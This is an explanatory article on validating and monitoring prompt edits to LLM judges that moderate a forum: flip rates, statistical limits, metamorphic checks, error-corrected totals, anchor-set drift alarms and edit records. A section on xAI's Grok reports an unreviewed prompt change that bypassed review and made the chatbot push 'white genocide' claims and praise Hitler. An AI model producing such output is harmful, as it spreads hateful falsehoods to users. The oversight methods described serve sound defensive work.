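Some of the 24 flips may be random variation and have nothing to do with the edit. To find out how many, the moderators run the old prompt again. Weng and colleagues subtract this background rate from the flip rate:

$$\Delta = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

In one test, researchers ran each unchanged prompt three times with temperature set to zero and counted how often two runs gave different verdicts. This background rate was 6.8% of pairs for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, about 7.9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped, compared with 4.3% of Haiku's. Subtracting the background rates leaves 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for Haiku, which suggests that Haiku is more sensitive to wording even though fewer of its verdicts flipped. An operator might still prefer Haiku because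 its verdicts vary less when the prompt stays the same. Using six runs instead of three changed the background rates by at most 0.4 percentage points, so three may be enough to estimate an overall rate.

In the forum example, suppose rerunning the old prompt changes nine of the 800 verdicts, five towards "blocked" and four towards "allowed". The new prompt's four flips towards "allowed" are no more than rerunning alone would produce. Its 20 flips towards "blocked" are 15 more than the rerun produced, which confirms that the edit has made the evaluator stricter.

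Weng and colleagues set a 5% limit on extra flips before they ran their study. The forum's prompt would easily pass that limit, with about 1.9% extra flips among the 800 posts, even though it wrongly blocks one in seven jokes about the author's own illness. Each group therefore needs its own limit and enough posts to test it. Weng and colleagues calculated that 300 cases gave them a better than 85% chance of detecting an extra flip rate of 5%, and 200 cases an 80% chance of detecting 7%.

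Both prompts have to run on the judge model that the forum will use, because rewording affects different cases for different judges. For any two of the main judges in the study, fewer than a fifth of the cases that flipped for at least one flipped for both. The model also has to be tested on the forum's own rule, even if results for that model have been published. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four main judges to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

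The moderators also need to decide beforehand how to count answers that their software can't read. Gemini 3 Flash returned 153 badly formatted verdicts on reworded policies in the main analysis. Its extra flip rate is 7.6% if those verdicts are left out and 26.6% if each one counts as a flip. *AdaGuard* counts unreadable answers as errors, which is sensible for a guardrail because a live system has to do something with every post.

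### When no verdicts flip

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still leave room for many errors. If the true rate of unwanted flips is r, the chance of seeing none in n posts is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 1% and n = 300, it is about 5%, so 300 posts without a flip can't rule out a rate much below 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A platform that judges a million posts could have a perfect result on 300 test cases and 10,000 unwanted changes in use.

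Many test sets may be too small to rule out a low fault rate. The first version of *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026), the study on general prompting advice, recommends 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every edit and large enough to detect new faults "with statistical confidence". But even if every case passes, the fault rate could still be as high as 6% with 50 cases, or 1.5% with 200. A set of that size can catch large mistakes quickly, and the forum could run it while the editor is still working on the wording.

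In the worked example, none of the verdicts on the 100 posts on other subjects changed, but the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%. Nearly all of the forum's 10,000 daily posts are on other subjects, so that could mean almost 300 changed verdicts a day. The moderators can reduce this uncertainty without labelling more posts by running both prompts on 30,000 old posts on other subjects and reading only those whose verdicts differ. If no verdicts differ, the upper limit falls to 0.01%, or about one post a day. This comparison finds only changed verdicts, so it won't reveal mistakes that the two prompts share or jokes that the new prompt should have blocked but still allows.

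A perfect score also means little if the comparison system has one too. Hu and colleagues tested their guard on attacks against AI agents and found no violations in the 48 cases they could check. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%, using the Wilson interval, which gives a slightly higher limit than the rule of three. But the agents had no violations without any guard either, so the test couldn't show that the guard had prevented anything. Likewise, testing the forum's new clause on posts that the old prompt already blocks can't show that the clause works.

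### Checks that need few labels

The moderators can learn more from posts they have already labelled by making temporary edits whose effects they know in advance. Software testers call the expected connection between two results a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error, uses these relations where nobody can specify the right output for each case. It notes that a system that fails a relation is faulty, but one that satisfies them all can still make mistakes.

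The table shows what should happen to the forum's three familiar jokes.

| Temporary edit | Clinic and axes | Sharing a flat with depression | Daniel Marsh's loyalty card |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (revised rule) | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Delete the clause on danger | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| Replace the whole rule with one about advertising | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Reverse the rule: "Members may joke about mental illness only if the joke presents people with a mental illness as dangerous" | allowed | blocked | blocked |
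| Move the rule to another place in the list | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Paraphrase the rule | blocked | allowed | blocked |

Deleting the clause restores the old standard, so the old reference labels apply to every post in the test. If the evaluator still blocks the clinic joke, the cause is probably its training or another rule, and its earlier success with the new clause is not evidence that it applied the clause. DynaGuard-8B failed this way in 64% of cases in *LPG*'s deletion test. The advertising rule is modeled on the training data for *SingGuard*, which sometimes pairs content with a single irrelevant rule.

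Reversal is the hardest of these checks to pass because the model must contradict what it learned in training. An evaluator that fails it may still apply a modest new clause correctly, so the forum might treat a failure as a warning instead of a reason to reject the edit. When a revision reverses a familiar judgement, as Meta's does, the check is much closer to the real task and should have a strict limit.

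Moving or paraphrasing the rule should flip no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt. An evaluator that changes its verdicts whenever anything in the prompt changes might pass the deletion test but would fail these two checks. The guard model in *Jev-Guard* had this weakness when it sorted 24 actions into categories. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 75% when Hu and colleagues only reversed the order of the categories. An evaluator that ignores its rules completely will pass both checks, so Weng and colleagues combine them with a change from a strict policy to a lenient one.

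A paraphrase must keep the policy's meaning, or the moderators will blame the evaluator for a change they made themselves. Weng and colleagues had three people compare each rewording with the original on six points: how strongly the policy forbids something, what it covers, its exceptions, where the burden of proof lies, the default verdict and how much risk it tolerates. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six unchanged, and 97% passed at the first attempt. The two wordings of the forum's rule compared earlier, one opening with a permission and the other with an order to block, might not meet this standard. The researchers treated a similar switch as a small change of meaning, and three of the four main judges leaned towards "safe" when the policy listed the safe conditions first.

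Even text that isn't part of the rule can change verdicts. Adding version numbers, audit dates and similar notes to the policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Weng and colleagues don't appear to have subtracted the background rate here, so some of these flips may be random, but most went the same way, which suggests that many are not. The forum should record each prompt's version somewhere the judge model can't read it.

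### Correcting totals for the evaluator's mistakes

An accepted prompt still makes some mistakes, and these distort any total calculated from its verdicts. For example, the moderators may want to know what share of posts breaks the new rule. Let p be the share that the evaluator blocks, q₁ its sensitivity (the share of rule-breaking posts it blocks) and q₀ its specificity (the share of acceptable posts it allows). If θ is the true share of rule-breaking posts, then

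$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The formula for θ is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that judge whether answers are correct. If the forum's evaluator blocks 8% of posts, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, then θ is 0.05 / 0.82, or about 6.1%.

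People have to label some cases to measure sensitivity and specificity, and any uncertainty in those measurements makes the corrected result uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this. In one of their examples, a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and marks 30% of all answers as correct. The corrected estimate of the share of correct answers is zero, because a judge with that specificity would mark 30% as correct even if every answer were wrong. Even with unlimited answers to judge, about 200 human labels are needed to make the interval narrower than 10 percentage points. They suggest starting with about ten labels for correct answers and ten for incorrect ones, then adding more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

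The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by J magnifies errors. With the forum's J of 0.82, an error of one percentage point in p shifts the estimate by 1.2 points. With a J of 0.1, the same error would shift it by 10 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and reusing the figures for another's can give misleading results. One judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. In biology, a comparison that reused one set of figures for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with high apparent confidence. In simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

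Fiedler compared answering models, but the same algebra applies when an operator edits a prompt, so each version of the prompt needs its own measurements. Suppose the forum reused the 99% specificity it had measured for the old prompt. The estimate would rise from 6.1% to 8.3%, and the moderators might conclude that members were posting more cruel jokes when the new prompt was only stricter.

PPI++, a newer method, takes the share of rule-breaking posts in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it with the evaluator's verdicts:

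$$\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here Ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that people marked as rule-breaking, the two p terms are the shares that the evaluator blocks among all posts and in the sample, and λ is a weight chosen to reduce random variation. If people mark 6% of the sample as rule-breaking, and the evaluator blocks 7.5% of the sample and 8% of all posts, then with λ = 0.8 the estimate is 6.4%.

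The two studies favour different methods because they address different problems. Fiedler found that PPI++ remained much more stable when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues point out that methods like PPI++ become biased when the labelled cases differ from the rest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator can stay accurate. It does so only if the judge's error rates are the same in both sets, which is unlikely when one set contains many borderline jokes. A forum can draw a random sample from its own posts, so PPI++ is probably the better choice there. The 1,000 posts from the acceptance test would be unsuitable for either method.

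Neither method corrects individual verdicts, so an accurate estimate of how many posts break the rule doesn't help a member whose joke about panic attacks was removed.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include. If the moderators never considered song lyrics, a prompt that blocks every quoted lyric about madness could still meet all their limits. Asgari and colleagues' revised checklist passed its test and then went wrong on new systems. Random posts from the forum help because they include subjects the moderators would not have chosen, but they can't include next month's slang or news. The forum therefore has to keep checking the prompt after release, and it can use some of the labelled posts as its anchor set.

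The test also can't show that the new standard is right, because the people who chose the standard also decided the labels. On the forum, moderators who had never had a mental illness might agree on every label and still misjudge which jokes hurt members who have had one.

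## Monitoring the evaluator in use and controlling who edits it

Once the forum's new prompt is in use, the evaluator's verdicts can still change if the supplier replaces the judge model or somebody edits the prompt. The moderators need to detect such changes and control edits. To detect changes, they can have the evaluator judge an anchor set, a fixed collection of posts with reference labels, at regular intervals.

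### How re-scoring the same cases reveals a changed judge

*Who Drifted* turns this idea into a precise method. It considers a company whose AI product answers customers while a language model judge scores the answers. The method aims to determine whether a fall in the average score comes from the product or the judge.

Before monitoring begins, the company sets aside some answers that people have scored, and it never changes these answers or their scores. After every fixed number of new answers, the judge also scores one of these old answers, chosen at random. A decline in the product can't affect the old answers, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge must have changed.

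For each re-scoring, let y be the judge's current score and h the human score, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

It is 0.5 when the judge and the humans agree, lower when the judge is harsher and higher when it is more lenient. The baseline b is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. A judge that was always slightly harsher than people therefore triggers an alarm only if it moves away from that baseline.

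The method keeps two running evidence scores, which both start at 1:

$$E_{\text{harsher}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(b - g_i)\bigr) \qquad\qquad E_{\text{lenient}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - b)\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of re-scorings so far. The bet λ determines how much one re-scoring counts. The method sets each bet using only earlier re-scorings and caps it so that no factor can be negative. If the judge rates several qualities, such as accuracy and coherence, each has its own pair of scores. The alarm sounds when any score reaches 2S/α, where S is the number of qualities and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm.

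Suppose the judge rates one quality and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the threshold is 2/0.05 = 40. The baseline is 0.50, and after an update a harsher judge gives a steady gap of 0.40. With a bet of 1, each re-scoring multiplies the evidence by 1 + (0.50 − 0.40) = 1.1. The evidence is 37.4 after 38 re-scorings and 41.1 after 39, so the alarm comes at the 39th. The largest bet allowed here, 2, would trigger the alarm at the 21st, but larger bets also reduce the evidence more whenever a gap is above 0.50.

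The forum's evaluator gives verdicts instead of scores, so the moderators can count "allowed" as 1 and "blocked" as 0. If the evaluator originally agreed with every label, b is 0.5. With a bet of 1, each wrongly blocked anchor multiplies the evidence for a harsher judge by 1.5, and each correct verdict leaves it unchanged. Ten wrongly blocked anchors are enough to set off the alarm, so a new judge model that wrongly blocked a fifth of the anchors would do so after about 50 re-scorings.

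### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

Many operators would instead run a standard significance test on the most recent re-scorings and repeat it whenever a new one arrives. At the usual 5% level, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. But the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 tests and 75% after 27.

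*Who Drifted* tried this on simulated streams, each with 1,200 answers and 240 re-scorings. The repeated tests raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Nearly all of these streams would probably have had a false alarm if each test hadn't reused most of the previous test's data. In the streams where the judge did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

The evidence score avoids this problem because its threshold limits the total risk of a false alarm across every look at the data. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, such a gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 40 coins, however long the game lasts. With two scores, the total risk is at most 5%. In the experiments, the method raised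 false alarms in 3% of the unchanged streams, below the 10% that its settings allowed.

### Deciding whether the judge or the system changed

The company also has a main alarm, which watches for falling scores on new answers. A harsher judge can set off both alarms, so the method needs a rule for interpreting them. Let τ be the position in the stream at which an alarm first sounds, or infinity if it never does, and let W be a waiting period called the guard window. The verdict is

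$$\begin{cases}\text{none} & \text{if neither alarm sounds}\\ \text{judge} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{anchor}} \le \tau_{\text{main}} + W\\ \text{system} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the main alarm sounds first, the company waits for W more answers before blaming the product, in case the anchor alarm also sounds. In one stream with a harsher judge, the anchor alarm sounded first, at answer 735, and the main alarm sounded at answer 1,098, so the change was attributed to the judge.

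The experiments used two human-rated datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. All the judges were Google Gemini models. A cheap model scored every item, while the main judge scored only a sample. In each stream, the change came at item 300. The table shows how often the method detected a switch to a newer, slightly more lenient judge model.

| Anchors | One re-scoring per | Detected, chatbot answers | Detected, summaries |
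|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The perfect result probably slightly overstates the method's performance. The same study's comparison of methods gives 97% for this case, apparently because two of the 60 alarms came before the change. The method also never attributed the new version's effects to the product, but this was an easy test because the main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

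The stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could set off the main alarm. With 200 anchors, one re-scoring per five items and a guard window of 300, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries, where the prompt had lowered scores more. With a guard window of 50, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers.

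In half of these 120 runs the product had also become worse, and "judge" still counted as correct. The product may therefore have become worse even when the verdict is "judge". The verdict means only that nobody should trust the main alarm until someone has dealt with the judge.

Re-scoring the anchors also has to reveal a change in the judge before the main alarm goes off. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 items, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With one re-scoring per five items and the main judge scoring 30% of new items, monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score everything. Re-scoring the anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

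Detecting the new version took a median of 498 items after the change, or about 100 re-scorings. A forum that re-scored 50 anchors a day would need about two days to notice a similar shift. A change that affects only one kind of post takes longer to detect, because the evidence score pools all the anchors. If the evaluator started to block jokes about the author's own illness, and these made up 2% of the anchors, the forum would need about ten days to collect the ten wrong verdicts that trigger an alarm.

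The pooled score can miss some changes altogether. If a new judge model wrongly blocks some harmless jokes and wrongly allows as many cruel ones, the average gap stays at 0.5 and neither score tends to grow. The moderators can avoid this by keeping separate scores for anchors labelled "allowed" and anchors labelled "blocked". That doubles the threshold to 80, but the number of wrongly blocked anchors needed to trigger the alarm rises only from 10 to 11.

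### Relabelling anchors when the standard changes

The method assumes that the human labels stay correct. Suppose the forum has 200 anchors, and 20 of them are jokes like the one about the clinic, which the old rule allowed. The moderators add the clause on danger, and the evaluator applies it perfectly. One re-scoring in ten now gives "blocked" for a post labelled "allowed", so after about 100 re-scorings the alarm signals that the evaluator has become harsher.

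If the evaluator doesn't apply the new clause, however, it still agrees with every old label and the alarm doesn't go off. A moderator who trusted the alarm might loosen the prompt until the evidence stopped growing, which would restore the standard the forum had just abandoned.

The moderators therefore have to relabel the affected anchors before the new prompt goes live. If they split the rule into yes/no questions, they only need to answer the new question about danger for anchors that joke about mental illness. They should also add anchors if the old set has few cases that the new clause covers, and remove any post that the prompt now uses as an example. The old labels are worth keeping with their dates, because they show which verdicts were right at the time.

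After relabelling, the moderators have to restart monitoring with a new baseline and reset both evidence scores to 1. They should measure the baseline only after the prompt has passed its acceptance test, because an earlier baseline can hide a failure. For example, if the evaluator fails to apply the clause, it allows 20 anchors now labelled "blocked", and its average gap is 0.55. If the moderators adopt 0.55 as the baseline, the alarm will not detect this failure. They also need to reset the main alarm, because its normal score comes from the old evaluator.

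Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. A forum that restarted monitoring 12 times a year, with a 5% risk each time, could have up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold from 40 to 400 would reduce the risk to 0.5% per restart, but in the example with a steady gap of 0.40, the alarm would come at the 63rd re-scoring instead of the 39th.

*Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the anchors periodically even without a known change, because people's understanding of a standard can shift gradually. How often to do so depends on the subject, and the study doesn't test any schedule.

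### When past cases need re-scoring

Statistics from before and after a change of prompt or judge model also can't be compared directly. Suppose the forum's old prompt blocked 3.0% of posts in March and its new prompt blocked 4.5% in April. To find out whether members are posting more cruel jokes, the moderators run the new prompt on the March posts. If it blocks 4.1% of them, 1.1 points of the 1.5-point rise come from the new prompt and 0.4 from the change in posts.

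Re-scoring is necessary whenever a comparison includes verdicts from two versions of the evaluator, as a chart of blocked posts over several months might. If all the verdicts come from one version, re-scoring adds nothing. Re-scoring a random sample of old cases is usually enough to correct an average, but ranking individual cases requires re-scoring each one.

The operator can re-score only what it has kept. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* describes an audit chain from preserved outputs through processed records to summary tables. The forum would have to keep blocked posts as well as published ones, along with any context the evaluator used, such as the news report above a comment. If the judge searches the web, re-scoring may still give a different result because the web has changed.

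New verdicts on old posts should not automatically lead to new penalties. A member who posted the clinic joke in March followed the rule in force at the time. But if the evaluator mistakenly blocked a post that the March rule allowed, the forum should restore it.

### What to record for each edit

To make these comparisons, the moderators need to know which prompt produced each verdict and why somebody changed it. Spotify's researchers recommend keeping a record of prompt changes, and the entry for the forum's revised rule might look like this:

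| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old and new text | Adds "or presents people with a mental illness as dangerous" |
| Reason | Moderators decided that such jokes do harm even when they name nobody |
| Intended effect | Block these jokes; leave all other verdicts unchanged |
| Editor and approver | Two named people, at least one responsible for the standard |
| Judge model | Exact version, with a hash if the forum runs its own copy |
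| Test results | Flips in each group, the limits set beforehand, and reruns of the old prompt |
| Reference labels | Version number and a list of relabelled anchors |
| In use from | Date and time |
| Way back | Previous prompt, judge model and labels |

Someone other than the writer should approve each edit, because the writer knows what the text is supposed to mean and may read that meaning into it. The approver needs to see the test results as well as the wording.

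A rollback plan has to cover the judge model and the labels as well as the prompt. If the forum has switched judge models since the last edit, restoring the old prompt pairs it with a model nobody has tested it on. If the moderators restore the prompt but leave the new labels in place, the anchor alarm will count verdicts that are correct under the old rule as errors.

The record also has to cover everything that can enter the prompt. Zhou points out that the documents a system retrieves can change its behaviour even if its code stays the same. If the forum's software adds a list of current slang to each request, editing that list changes the prompt. Changing the code that assembles the prompt also changes it, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found out in 2025.

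### Two prompt changes at xAI

xAI has published accounts of two faulty changes to the instructions of Grok, a chatbot that replies to users of the social network X. Grok is not an evaluator. But like an evaluator, it follows a prompt that its operators can change without retraining the model, and both changes took effect without adequate review.

The first happened on 14 May 2025. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and Grok began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

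The company promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its prompts on GitHub. It didn't say who had made the change or publish its text. Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what happened inside the company that runs it.

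Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to the software around the model on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the prompt, which stayed there for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. xAI then experimented with the instructions to find the harmful ones. These included a line about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

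xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called this "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. She said that nobody had altered the model or its training data, and that the company had since added more pre-release tests. But she said that xAI already evaluates Grok extensively before any update, and xAI's public account doesn't explain why those evaluations didn't stop this one.

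Other evidence complicates the company's explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI deliberately changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. This text was different from the outdated instructions that xAI later blamed. Musk also gave a different cause, writing that his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (News From The States).

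These accounts can all be partly true. The developer Ian Bicking, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, argued that changing the prompt would not make other companies' models behave this way. The outdated lines may have triggered the behaviour while the model's training made it possible.

Outsiders couldn't check xAI's account against the public record, because Willison found that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the prompts xAI published. The company updated those published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. On 15 July he could follow a different fix in detail, because xAI had published the lines telling Grok to give its own analysis instead of repeating Musk's opinions.

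The July incident is a reason for the forum to check the prompt that actually reaches the judge model. The software can hash the assembled fixed parts of the prompt and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. If they differ, it can use the last approved prompt and alert the moderators. This would catch an outdated instruction or a change by one employee at the next request, provided the same person can't also alter the check. Checking the anchor set is slower. At 50 re-scorings a day, even the 39 in the earlier example would take nearly 19 hours, which is longer than the faulty instructions were in Grok's prompt. The moderators still need anchors to detect changes inside a supplier's model, because checking their own prompt can't reveal them.

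Neither safeguard prevents a bad edit by someone with the authority to approve it. According to The Decoder, tests by The New York Times found that xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the political right on more than half of the questions by 11 July. Jewish Insider reported that when the Pentagon planned to use Grok, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could change its outputs on his own. An approval rule has little value if the organisation's owner can ignore it, though an accurate record would at least show who made the decision.

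### How much delay is worth accepting

Review slows down prompt editing, whose main attraction is speed. In the invented acceptance test described earlier, the new prompt would correctly block about 42 cruel jokes a day and wrongly block 28 harmless ones. If a review takes two days, 84 cruel jokes stay up in the meantime. If half of all edits have a fault of this size and the forum would otherwise take t days to notice it, releasing an edit without review wrongly blocks an average of 14t harmless jokes. Review then prevents more errors than it causes if a fault would otherwise last more than six days.

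This calculation treats leaving up a cruel joke as no worse than removing a harmless one, and the moderators may disagree. It also assumes that every fault does an ordinary amount of damage. An edit like the ones at xAI can do far more in a few hours, which is another reason to check every change before release, including those meant only to tidy the wording.

The forum can avoid much of the delay by running both prompts during the review and sending a post to a moderator whenever their verdicts differ. At the rates above, moderators would receive at least 70 posts a day. They can enforce the new rule on the 42 cruel jokes from the first day and let the 28 harmless ones through. They would also see the new prompt's mistakes on current posts. Running both prompts doubles the computation and takes some of the moderators' time, which might be impractical for a platform with millions of posts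 a day.

MLOps Community, a site for engineers who run machine-learning systems, recommends releasing changes gradually. In a "shadow" release, the new version judges live cases but its verdicts have no effect. In a "canary" release, it decides a small share of the cases. If the forum's faulty prompt judged only 5% of posts, it would wrongly block one or two harmless jokes a day instead of 28. But in a canary release, two members who posted the same joke at the same time could get different verdicts, so a shadow release seems fairer when an edit changes what people may say.

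Some edits can't wait two days, for instance if members start sharing a new coded insult after an attack. The forum could let an editor release such an edit as soon as a second person has approved it and the prompt has passed a short automatic test, which might take minutes. The software could then restore the previous prompt after 48 hours unless the edit has passed the full test by then.
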